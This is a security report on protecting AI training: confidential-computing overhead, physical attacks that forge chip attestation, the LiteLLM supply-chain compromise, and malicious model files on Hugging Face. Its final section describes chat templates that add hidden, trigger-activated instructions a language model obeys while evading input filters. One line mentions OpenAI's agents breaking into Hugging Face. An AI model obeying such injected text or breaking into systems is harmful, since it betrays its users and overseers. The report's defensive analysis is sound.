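Three other groups of measurements give context for the B200 figures. They were made on different hardware and against different baselines, so the table can't be used to rank the products.

| Source | Hardware | Task | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Up to eight B200s | Tuned inference | About 1–3% less output |
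| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | About 10–13% more time, or 24% with FP8 |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Inference | 4.4–7.5% less output |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Inference | 35–63% less output |
| Lee and colleagues | Four GPUs with imitated encryption | Training | On average 8.7 times as long |

Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an older language model. They compared similar protected and unprotected machines rented from Microsoft's cloud, which is less exact than switching the protection on and off on a single machine. Intel supported the research and supplied hardware, so the paper's favourable findings about Intel's processors deserve some caution, but the GPU results come from a machine with an AMD processor.

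The overhead fell as the GPU handled more requests at once and longer inputs. Asad and Grunseid saw the same general pattern on a single GPU, because fixed delays matter less when each step contains more work. This effect may also explain part of the result from Schambach and colleagues, whose performance loss shrank from 63% to 35% as they increased the number of simultaneous requests from 1 to 64. They call their system's overhead negligible relative to a virtual machine that is already confidential, whereas the table compares it with an unprotected machine.

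The H100 also protects less than the newer chips. It doesn't encrypt its main memory or the direct links between GPUs (Chrapek et al.). It relies on barriers inside the chip, which ACM Queue describes as firewalls that stop the processor and neighbouring GPUs from reading a protected region of memory. NVIDIA offers a mode for eight H100s, but it leaves the direct links unencrypted, according to the forum thread. An organisation that rents H100s therefore has to choose between stronger protection on one GPU and better performance on eight.

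In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (July 2026), NVIDIA claims 98% of normal performance, which is close to the best independent results. This figure is best read as what a well-tuned inference service can achieve, and it is of little use for estimating training performance.

### Training on more than one machine

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on up to 1,024 GPUs, which would fill 128 machines like the one in the benchmark. Asad and Grunseid tested only one machine and explain why using several would be harder. A network card can normally read a GPU's memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this, so data sent between machines has to pass through the CPU at each end, with more encryption on the way.

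Chrapek and colleagues cite a measurement of 3 gigabytes per second between protected H100 machines, compared with 40 between unprotected ones. One set of corrections for the 41-billion-weight model, at two bytes each, is 82 gigabytes. Sending it once would take about 27 seconds between protected machines and 2 seconds between unprotected ones, while the whole training step takes about 14 seconds on an unprotected machine. Engineers can reduce the delay by using several connections at once or exchanging corrections less often, and newer hardware may be faster. But the estimate suggests that the 10–13% figure from one machine would be far too optimistic for a large cluster.

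A new standard called TDISP would let a GPU and a network card join the same protected environment, so they could exchange data directly again. Asad and Grunseid expect it to remove the detour through the processors, although the hardware and software they used did not yet support it. NVIDIA's next generation also extends protection to a larger group of GPUs. VentureBeat reports that its Vera Rubin NVL72 system encrypts every connection in a rack of 72 GPUs. A training run the size of Olmo 3's would still need 15 racks and a fast, protected network between them.

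There is little public evidence that anyone trains large models this way, and even less for training across many machines. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) says that confidential virtual machines with several GPUs make large-scale training possible on untrusted machines, which is a claim about what the hardware permits. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a version of the company's technology to developers of the most advanced models, but the technical posts of July and September 2026 listed on its *Confidential Compute* page are about inference. The training runs that Asad and Grunseid describe were speed tests on one machine.

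This may be partly because the software is so new. The release notes for NVIDIA's 580 driver list confidential mode on the B200 generation only for single GPUs, and a user on the company's forum reported that eight GPUs worked together with release 590. Some companies may also be training this way without announcing it. Attestation reports could eventually help them prove how they trained a model, but so far outsiders have few such claims to check.

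For now, the technology suits projects that need their secret material only at the end of training. The hospital group can start from an image model that someone else trained on public pictures, then train it on patients' scans using one protected machine, so the large, fast cluster never has to hold patient records. A company that wants to protect the weights of a leading language model gains much less, because the weights would spend months on an unprotected cluster before they reached the protected machine.

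## Physical attacks on confidential computing

Attestation is only as reliable as the signing keys inside the chips. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik LLC announced an attack, TEE.fail, that had extracted such a key from a recent Intel server with less than $1,000 of equipment. Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had become public about a month earlier.

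### What the three teams did

A server's processor keeps most of its working data in memory modules, which are separate circuit boards plugged in beside it. In a confidential machine, the processor encrypts protected data before sending it to these modules. All three teams placed a small device called an interposer between the processor and a module so they could observe or alter the traffic. An attacker has to open the server to install one. The TEE.fail team also needed control of the operating system. A machine's owner always has that control, and confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from someone who has it.

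*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes recording the memory addresses that a processor requested, without the contents, and inferring from the pattern what the program was doing. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment to make such recordings, which they consider vastly too high. They built theirs from secondhand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. The price matters because companies that relied on TEEs had often argued that physical attacks needed a well-funded laboratory.

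| Attack | Processors affected | Cost of equipment | What the team obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel's third-generation Xeon, with DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM | The same Intel generation, and AMD servers | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD's Zen 5, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Keys for signing SGX and TDX attestations; on AMD, a program's signing keys |

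Intel's older SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and its AMD equivalent, SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine. DDR5 is the newer kind of memory. TEE.fail is the most relevant of the three attacks to machine learning, because protected GPUs depend on a confidential virtual machine to attest to the rest of the computer.

WireTap and TEE.fail only read the memory traffic. The WireTap team extracted its key in less than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Battering RAM alters the traffic so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory, and an attacker can use one address to reach what a protected program stored at the other. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham, says it leaves no trace. The same team published a cheaper attack, BadRAM, in 2024, which Intel and AMD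 fixed in software, but those fixes did not stop Battering RAM.

### How repetition gave the keys away

The encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same content at the same address always produces the same encrypted result until the machine changes its key. The teams exploited this property without breaking the encryption itself.

Suppose a program repeatedly stores either "yes" or "no" at one address. An observer can't read either word, but sees the same encrypted pattern each time the same word is stored. Once the observer learns which pattern stands for "yes", they can read every later answer. This works best when there are few possible values, because the observer can compile a dictionary of patterns and their meanings. Signing programs can be vulnerable because they often look up a few prepared values in an order that depends on the secret key, so someone who can recognise the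 values can work out the key.

The usual remedy is to include in the encryption a value that changes with every write, such as a counter. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers did this. Intel dropped it on servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, according to Chuang and colleagues. Customers had good reason to want the larger memory, since the weights of the model that Asad and Grunseid trained take up about 160 times as much space as the older design could protect.

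### What a stolen key does to a training job

A signing key is far more useful to an attacker than most other secrets in the machine. With the key from one Intel server, Chuang and colleagues could sign any SGX or TDX report they chose, on any computer. The server had all of Intel's current updates and a fully trusted status, so requiring an up-to-date machine would not have protected customers.

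Suppose a dishonest technician at the cloud company wants the hospital group's scans. He extracts a signing key from a server he has bought, so he never has to open a machine in the data centre. He copies the group's encrypted files from ordinary cloud storage, then uses the key to sign a false report that lists exactly the approved software and sends it to the group's key server. The signature and the hashes are correct, so the server releases the decryption key, and he can read the scans and the pretrained model on an unprotected computer.

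If he can redirect the whole job to that computer, he also gets the new weights as training produces them. He could alter the scans or the weights during training and return a model with a backdoor, along with a false report that nobody touched it. The hospital group would trust this model more than one trained on an ordinary rented machine, although it would have less reason to.

The key server in this example also requires a report from each GPU. Chuang and colleagues passed this check by presenting a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, so they didn't need to extract a signing key from NVIDIA's hardware. The random number in a GPU's report prevents the reuse of an old report, but it doesn't prove which computer the GPU is in. The processor's attestation is meant to prove that, and the team could already forge it.

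They tested this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network. One hosts notebooks, in which many researchers write and run code, and the other is a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. Neither was a large training run, and the team did not claim to have read data from a GPU's memory, but a training job that relies on the same two reports would have the same weakness.

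The results for AMD were narrower. The hypervisor on earlier AMD processors could watch encrypted memory for repetition without any special device. AMD's newest processors block this, but the interposer made it possible again, and the team recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine. The team did not forge an AMD attestation, but a thief who can watch encrypted memory may not need to do so to steal model weights. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted weights this way.

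### The manufacturers' replies

Intel responded that WireTap and Battering RAM were both outside the protection its memory encryption offers. It cited its own 2021 paper, which had already said that such attacks were outside this protection, and declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel repeated this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its response to the TEE.fail attack. AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

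NVIDIA's position is less clear. According to CyberInsider, the TEE.fail team notified all three companies between April and August 2025, and all three acknowledged the findings. NVIDIA had already warned in release notes for the older H100 that a sophisticated attacker with physical access might capture encrypted data and try to break the encryption. It suggested restarting the virtual machine to create new keys. However, in a blog post introducing confidential computing on the same chip, NVIDIA listed physical attacks among the dangers that remain on ordinary virtual machines, then presented its technology as a solution. A reader could easily conclude that the technology protects against physical attacks.

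Intel and AMD are right that they had published the limits of their protection. A manufacturer also has to limit what it protects against, because someone with enough time and equipment can attack any chip. But the machine's operator, the party customers most want to guard against, also has physical access. Strictly interpreted, the manufacturers' promise covers attacks by the operator's software and remote administrators, but not by an employee who tampers with the hardware. That protection is still useful, though how useful depends on who owns the building where the machine is kept.

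### Three users and their landlords

A laboratory with its own data centre controls who enters, so it has the best chance of keeping interposers out. The main risk is an insider, such as a technician who has a legitimate reason to open servers because he replaces faulty memory modules. The laboratory can send two people to each repair and inspect new servers for added parts before using them. Linwei Ding's case showed that it shouldn't rely on badge records alone.

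Confidential computing is still worthwhile for such a laboratory because remote break-ins are a large part of the threat, and an intruder who takes over the hypervisor remotely can't install an interposer. The laboratory's key server should also accept attestation reports only from processors the laboratory owns, so that it rejects a forged report signed with a key from someone else's machine.

The tenant of a large cloud has to rely on the cloud company for physical security. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for making physical attacks harder, notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are less vulnerable to them. An attacker there also has to work out which of many servers runs the tenant's job, and a cloud company has a lot to lose if customers learn that its staff tamper with machines. But KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as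 possible routes to a server, and a cloud company may have little power to refuse a government.

For the hospital group, a large cloud provider still seems a reasonable choice, because criminals who want patient records can usually find easier ways to get them than entering a guarded building. A company whose weights a foreign government might want should be more careful, because bribing a technician or placing one of their own is well within the means of the strongest attackers in RAND's ranking.

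But good guards don't help against the technician who uses a key from his own server, so the hospital group needs to know that the report came from a machine in the cloud company's building. Intel says platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying their certificates during attestation. The group should ask its cloud company for that evidence before putting any key on the server. If the company can't provide it, the group is trusting every genuine Intel machine of that type in the world, including any that a thief has opened.

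The tenant of an unknown host is in the weakest position. Some services rent out GPUs that belong to strangers, and many blockchain networks let any computer, anywhere, join if it passes attestation. In both cases, the host owns the machine, has unlimited time alone with it and can profit from cheating. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator in BuilderNet, a network that helps assemble blocks for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, could extract the network's configuration secrets and trade ahead of other users without detection.

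A low price doesn't justify the risk of a physical attack. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 34-day training run on eight GPUs costs about $13,000. An unknown host that charged half as much would save the hospital group $6,500, but the group would have to trust that host with all its patients' scans. The claim that confidential virtual machines make large-scale training possible on untrusted hardware is therefore too strong for current processors. Such hosts are better suited to training on public data, provided the model's owner doesn't mind the weights being stolen and can test the trained model for tampering.

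### Repairs, and an attack without a screwdriver

Intel has told the TEE.fail team that an update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors. *TEE Anchor* likewise concludes that a full repair requires a new encryption engine inside the processor, and in September 2026 it still described deterministic encryption as the method current TEEs use. Faster or more thoroughly encrypted links between GPUs, such as those in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system, don't fix the problem by themselves, because the weakness is in the processor's main memory.

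Intel offers an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. It attaches a short cryptographic check to data in memory so that the processor can detect whether someone has substituted or moved it. Intel recommends the mode against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel offers no comparable defense against attacks that only observe memory traffic, such as TEE.fail, which worked on the fifth-generation Xeon.

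Most of the other remedies try to establish where a machine is or who looks after it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure customers that a confidential virtual machine runs in a data centre. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse machines. Customers can also list individual processors in buildings they trust and send secrets only to those. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects were already introducing location checks and such lists.

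These remedies are practical because they work with the hardware customers already have. They also bring back some of the trust that confidential computing was supposed to remove, because someone has to vouch for the building and could be lying or mistaken. That trust is easier to justify with a cloud company than with an anonymous host, because a hospital group can read the company's contract and audit reports and sue if they turn out to be false.

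Location checks may not be enough for some AMD processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processor. The attack combines flaws in the chip's security processor and in the circuit that guards its permanent secrets to recover the seed from which the chip derives its attestation key. Someone who obtains that seed can forge attestation reports, as the TEE.fail team did on Intel, without installing anything in the server.

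Guarding the building does little to stop an attacker who can work through the machine's software, and a list of trusted processors would still include the compromised chip. The hospital group could configure its key server to reject reports from Milan processors and rent newer ones. It should also limit what one forged report can unlock, for instance by encrypting each batch of scans with a separate key and releasing a key only when a scheduled job needs it. An attacker who passed the check once would then get one batch instead of the whole archive.

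## The LiteLLM compromise and the breach at Mercor

Encrypting each batch of scans with its own key does little good if the program that decrypts them has loaded an infected library. In March 2026, attackers hid malicious code in two versions of LiteLLM, a free library that lets programs use AI models from many companies. The code was designed to steal passwords and keys. The attackers had probably obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials by infecting Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their software. One of the companies affected was Mercor, which supplies training data to large AI developers.

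### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Trivy searches software for known flaws. Developers often run it in their build pipelines, where it may have access to the credentials for publishing software.

The attack on Trivy began in late February, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), a post-mortem by the scanner's maintainer. Attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's pipeline and extracted an access token, which works like a password for programs. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it didn't revoke all the old ones at the same time. OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials.

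On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also tampered with trivy-action, an add-on that runs the scanner on the code-hosting site GitHub, by pointing 76 of its 77 version labels at malicious code. A pipeline that had requested the same version by one of these labels for years now received the malicious code. The attackers copied the author names, dates and messages from the original changes onto their own. The malicious code ran first and the real scan followed, so users still saw the results they expected.

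The Trivy team contained the attack after about three hours, but Aqua Security treats any use of trivy-action until the next morning as unsafe. On 22 March the attackers regained access and published two more malicious versions.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, report in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM's pipeline ran one of the infected copies of Trivy. The pipeline's configuration didn't specify a version of Trivy. All the pipeline's steps, from testing to publishing, shared one environment. The publishing credentials were always available there as environment variables, which are settings that programs in the environment can read. The infected scanner could therefore read the credentials, although a scanner has no reason to publish anything.

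Dholakia and Jaff present this as their current understanding and don't say which day the scanner ran. If it ran on 19 or 20 March, LiteLLM had about four days to replace the stolen credentials before anyone used them. Aqua Security published guidance for Trivy's users on 20 March, but a small team may not have realised that a problem with its scanner also put its publishing credentials at risk.

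On 24 March the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline and uploaded their own packages to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which Python programmers install most of their software. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Neither had a matching release on LiteLLM's GitHub page, but few people check for one before installing an update.

### What the malicious versions did

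Both versions searched the computer for credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists environment variables, database passwords, cloud service keys, Kubernetes tokens and SSH keys, which are used to connect to other machines. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, which looked like LiteLLM's own address but belonged to the attackers.

If the malicious code found a suitable token on a Kubernetes cluster, it read every secret stored in the cluster and tried to start a program with full privileges on each machine, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). That program installed a backdoor that would let the attackers return even after the victim had removed LiteLLM.

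These lists of targets don't include model weights or training data, but a thief with the right cloud key can copy both later from another computer. A training machine often holds such a key because it has to save checkpoints to storage. The theft would look like an authorised account downloading files, which is harder to spot than a strange program on the training machine.

The malicious code started differently in the two versions. In 1.82.7, it was in LiteLLM's proxy, a server that passes requests on to AI models. Python normally runs a package's code only after a program imports the package, so a copy that no program imported would have done nothing.

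Version 1.82.8 also contained a file called litellm_init.pth. Python reads .pth files every time it starts, mainly to learn where else to look for packages, but it also runs any line in them that begins with "import". The malicious code therefore ran whenever someone started any Python program in an environment where this version was installed. Proulx (2026), who investigated the attack for the security company Boost Security, likewise found that the code ran even if a program did not import LiteLLM.

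This technique also led to the attack's discovery, because the file started a second copy of Python, which read the same file and started a third, and so on until the machine crashed. An engineer at FutureSearch, an AI research company, investigated one of these crashes, and the company was the first to report the package to PyPI. If the attackers had tested their code more carefully, the package might have stayed on PyPI for much longer. They tried to slow the response by using a hijacked account to close the public discussion on GitHub, which hundreds of bots had filled with spam.

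LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, and many news reports repeated that figure. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours. PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine. PyPI also received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so a quarantine at 40 minutes would have happened before PyPI had received any reports.

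In that time, users downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates from LiteLLM's usual traffic that 40 to 50% of installations were taking whatever version was newest. The number of victims is much harder to estimate because an automated pipeline may install the same package many times a day. Corgea (2026), a security vendor, relayed an August estimate of roughly 434,000 exposed pipelines at more than 2,500 organisations. That is over three times the number of downloads. Companies that download a package once and share it internally could account for some of the difference, but the estimate deserves caution. An exposed pipeline also hasn't necessarily lost anything.

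### What Mercor confirmed and what the extortionists claimed

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training material for AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026). The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks on the internet, reports that at the end of March Mercor became the first organisation to publicly acknowledge that the campaign had harmed it.

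Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM, that it had contained the incident, and that outside specialists were investigating. It did not say how the attackers had moved from LiteLLM to its data.

Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks this down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* describes a claim of only hundreds of gigabytes. The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's data, but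 they don't show how much.

The Next Web attributes the four-terabyte figure to Mercor's findings, but two days later TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) noted that Mercor had not confirmed the amount. It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data. Many investigators attribute the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks to a group called TeamPCP, and researchers at Wiz believe the two groups had begun to work together, so one may have passed stolen credentials to the other.

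In a later notice on its website, Mercor went further than its first statement and said the March incident had compromised sensitive personal data, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company faced at least seven class-action lawsuits by 23 April. The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor disputes the claims and called them speculative.

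AI developers also worried that the thieves might have learned how the companies train their models. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and later confirmed this to the Journal. OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. Anthropic had made no public comment by 4 April, according to The Next Web. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that outsiders had used a contractor's credentials and information from the Mercor leak to access Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating (Fortune (2026)).

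No one has publicly confirmed that training methods leaked, but the worry was reasonable. A developer that wants doctors to grade a model's answers has to explain what a good answer looks like. Those instructions show what the developer is trying to improve and how it measures progress, so they are technical documentation even if nobody labels them that way. A supplier that works for several competitors may hold such instructions from all of them. A developer that restricts its own documents as tightly as RAND recommends can still have its grading instructions leak through a supplier.

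Developers have to share some of this material, but they can share less of it. A supplier's graders need the instructions for the current task and perhaps a few examples, but developers can usually withhold the model's name and the results of earlier tests. Contracts can require the supplier to store each customer's work separately and delete it after delivery. Tampering is also a risk, because an intruder who can read training examples may be able to change them. None of the reports about Mercor mentions altered data, but after a breach like this one a customer would be wise to check recent deliveries before training on them.

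### Packages that nobody chose to install

FutureSearch installed version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM unintentionally, as a dependency of a plug-in for the code editor Cursor.

Suppose a data engineer at the hospital group wants a tool that summarises radiologists' notes. She installs a package called note-summary and carefully specifies version 2.1. The package needs agent-kit, which in turn needs LiteLLM. (The first two names are invented.) On the morning of 24 March, the installer would have made these choices:

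| Package | Required by | Version requested | Version installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| note-summary | The engineer | Exactly 2.1 | 2.1 |
| agent-kit | note-summary | 5.0 or later | 5.3 |
| LiteLLM | agent-kit | 1.80 or later | 1.82.8 |

She may never have heard of LiteLLM, and its name does not appear in her own code. But the next time she starts Python, the malicious code runs with her permissions, so it can read any database password stored in her account. She might miss a security warning for LiteLLM users to replace their credentials because she doesn't know she is one of them.

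Attackers have used hidden dependencies against machine-learning teams before. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI with the same name as a package that PyTorch's nightly builds depended on. People who followed the usual instructions to install those builds could receive the malicious package instead.

The hospital group could find such packages with a software inventory that lists everything in an environment, including the dependencies of dependencies. The inventory is most useful if the group makes it before an attack, rather than while rushing to find which machines have the infected version.

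### Fixed versions and the container images

A team can fix, or "pin", the version of every package it uses. The best way is to use a lock file, which lists each package and all its dependencies with their versions and hashes. The installer refuses any file whose hash doesn't match. PyPI warns that pip freeze, a common command for recording installed packages, saves only names and versions and so doesn't produce a proper lock file.

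A lock file made on 23 March would have protected the data engineer, because it would have specified LiteLLM 1.82.6 or older. She wouldn't have needed the file's hashes, since the attackers published new versions and left the old ones alone. Hashes matter if an attacker replaces the code behind an old version, as happened with trivy-action. Users of trivy-action were safe if they had requested the code by its hash, according to the security advisory reproduced by GCVE. Most people who had requested it by version label received the malicious code, and GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered labels.

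LiteLLM could have protected itself in the same way by pinning its version of Trivy. It built its software on another service, CircleCI, so it may have downloaded the infected scanner rather than the GitHub add-on. In that case, pinning a version number would probably have been enough, although pinning a hash would have worked either way.

LiteLLM's developers also say that their official container image, a ready-made package for running the proxy, was unaffected because its build pins dependencies to specific versions and doesn't rely on the infected PyPI packages. This is plausible, but pinning can't be the whole explanation, because the infected package was LiteLLM itself. The developers appear to build the image from their code on GitHub, which they say the attackers had not altered. This would have kept the malicious PyPI versions out of the image even if some of its other dependencies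 had not been pinned.

Luck may also have helped. Dholakia and Jaff list the credentials for publishing container images among those the infected scanner could read, so the attackers might have been able to replace the image if they had tried. Customers who built their own containers that day and installed LiteLLM without pinning its version were not protected.

A lock file does not protect against a package that was already compromised when the file was created or updated. If the data engineer had updated hers at noon on 24 March, it would have recorded the malicious version with a correct hash. Others who used the file would then have received that version from any cache that still held it, even after PyPI had removed it.

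### Waiting before an update

PyPI suggests that teams configure their installers to ignore new packages, such as those less than three days old. A one-day delay would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM versions. It would also have protected the data engineer when she updated her lock file, so delays and lock files work well together. The installer uv already supported such delays, and PyPI expected pip, the standard installer, to follow in April.

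Aqua Security's paid product is an example of how delay can work in practice. It contains a modified copy of Trivy that deliberately lags behind the free version, and staff review new code before adding it. The malicious version of Trivy never reached the paid product.

A delay only helps if someone discovers the problem in the meantime. FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware because it had installed the package within about an hour of its release. If everybody had waited three days, nobody's machine would have crashed that morning. PyPI works with researchers who scan new uploads, so victims aren't the only ones who can discover malware, but code that stays inactive for a week could go unnoticed until the delay is over. Attackers can also evade a check that relies on dates. The altered versions of trivy-action carried dates from 2021 and 2022, so a tool that checked only those dates would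 have accepted them.

Delaying updates or keeping fixed versions in place is also risky, because some updates repair dangerous flaws. The break-in at LastPass, for example, began with a flaw that an update would have repaired. A company that stops updating because of the LiteLLM attack may avoid the next malicious package but suffer a break-in through a publicly known flaw.

PyPI recommends combining the delay with a scanner for known flaws and letting urgent fixes through. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, already exempt security updates from the delay by default. This seems sensible, though the right exception depends on the machine. A proxy that accepts requests from the internet may need a fix the same day, while a training machine that accepts no outside connections can usually wait a few days. The credentials on the training machine are a good reason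 to wait, since a malicious release could steal them.

### Short-lived credentials and separate build steps

LiteLLM's publishing token remained valid until someone cancelled it, so the attackers could keep it for days and choose when to use it. PyPI offers an alternative called Trusted Publishing. Before publishing a package, a build service such as GitHub proves to PyPI which project it is publishing for and receives a token that soon expires. Such a token, if stolen on 20 March, would have expired by the 24th.

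Trusted Publishing would therefore probably have stopped the LiteLLM attack, provided the team had also deleted its old token. It might not have stopped attackers who were ready to act at once, because malicious code running in the same step that publishes the package may be able to request a short-lived token and use it immediately. In December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, by abusing the project's build pipeline and then its PyPI token, so replacing the token alone would have left the pipeline open.

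PyPI also recommends that a person approve each publication. This takes a maintainer a minute or two and gives them a chance to notice a release that nobody planned. But the maintainer needs to check the release's contents, since a malicious change can look routine.

LiteLLM's decision to separate the steps of its pipeline addresses the cause more directly. Dholakia and Jaff plan to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in isolated environments. An infected scanner could then read LiteLLM's source code, which is public anyway, but not the credentials for publishing it. The separation would work even if nobody knew that Trivy was infected, whereas a waiting period depends on someone finding out in time. LiteLLM is applying the same reasoning as the hospital group did with its restricted areas, but to programs that a team may think of as part of its defences.

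If LiteLLM could have made only one of these changes before March, separating the scanner from the publishing credentials would probably have been the best choice. Pinning Trivy's version would also have prevented this attack, with less work, but it would have left the credentials exposed to the next infected tool. Since the attack, LiteLLM has made both changes, adopted short-lived credentials, and begun signing its container images.

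On 27 March, attackers in the same campaign also published malicious versions of Telnyx, a package for telephone services. These stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, even though reports from trusted researchers triggered PyPI's automatic quarantine. Telnyx is not an AI package, but its users needed the same defences. Telnyx has since moved to Trusted Publishing too, according to Akamai (2026).

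Companies that only use such packages can't control how the maintainers publish them, so they also need to limit what an infected package could do. The hospital group could install and test new software on a machine with no patient records or cloud keys, then copy the approved versions to the training area. It could also let the training machines connect only to a short list of known addresses. The malicious code could still have run there, but it could not have connected to models.litellm.cloud, which would not have been on the list.

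## Malicious model files on Hugging Face

A downloaded model can do the same harm as an infected package, because some model files contain instructions that a computer runs while opening them. The hospital group starts its tumour detector from an image model that someone else trained, so it has to open at least one stranger's file. Hugging Face is the obvious source, with nearly 3.3 million public model repositories in November 2026. A repository is a folder with a model's weights, settings and description. OpenAI's agents had to break into the site in July 2026, but anyone with an account can create a repository and upload a malicious model to it.

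### How opening a model runs someone else's program

Many PyTorch models use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out in order to rebuild an object, one after another. Most of these instructions only put numbers and names in place. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three kinds that can do harm. An import instruction fetches a function by name from the software on the computer. An invocation instruction runs that function with values from the file. An alteration instruction changes an object that already exists, possibly one outside the model.

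Legitimate model files also need instructions that tell Python which functions to import and run. To restore a layer of an image model, Python imports the function that builds a table of weights and runs it with the saved numbers. A malicious file instead makes Python import a function that passes commands to the operating system, and run it with a command the attacker has chosen. The command runs while the model is loading, with all the permissions of the engineer who opened the file. The file can still build a working model, so the engineer may notice nothing.

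Custom loading code is a more open way to run code on a user's machine. When a model has an unusual design, its author can supply Python files that define it and list them in the model's settings for the loading library to use. Transformers, Hugging Face's own library, runs these files only if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code. The code then runs with the user's permissions, before the library reads any weights. Many legitimate models need this option, so a malicious model that requires it looks routine.

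Language models come with another small program, the chat template. Before every reply, the software that runs the model uses the template to turn the conversation into the single continuous text the model reads, marking who wrote what. If the software gives templates access to Python, a malicious template can run commands on the computer. According to the software security company JFrog, the only publicly known case of this with GGUF, a popular format for running language models on one's own computer, involved old versions of a single library.

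A template can also do harm without running any command. It can add sentences to the conversation that never appear in the chat window, and the model will treat them as part of its instructions. The security company Pillar described such templates in July 2025. Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, then tested them on 18 models and four programs for running them. A template can add the hidden sentences only when a trigger phrase appears. It adds them after the software has checked the user's message, so a filter on user input won't catch them.

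### What the Malspark scan looked for

On 26 November 2026, the security site Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that five were malicious and had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times by the next day.

The scan focused on GGUF files. A GGUF file consists of a header followed by the model's weights. The header holds the settings and usually the chat template, and it also records where the weights end. Programs such as llama.cpp ignore anything after that point, so an attacker can append a complete program there without affecting the model.

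Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) reports that Malspark's scan found 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, which held 2.56 million gigabytes of weights. Downloading all of that would have been impractical, so Malspark fetched only the header and the end of each file. Its software examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. People then reviewed the suspicious repositories and excluded those that looked like security research, which left five.

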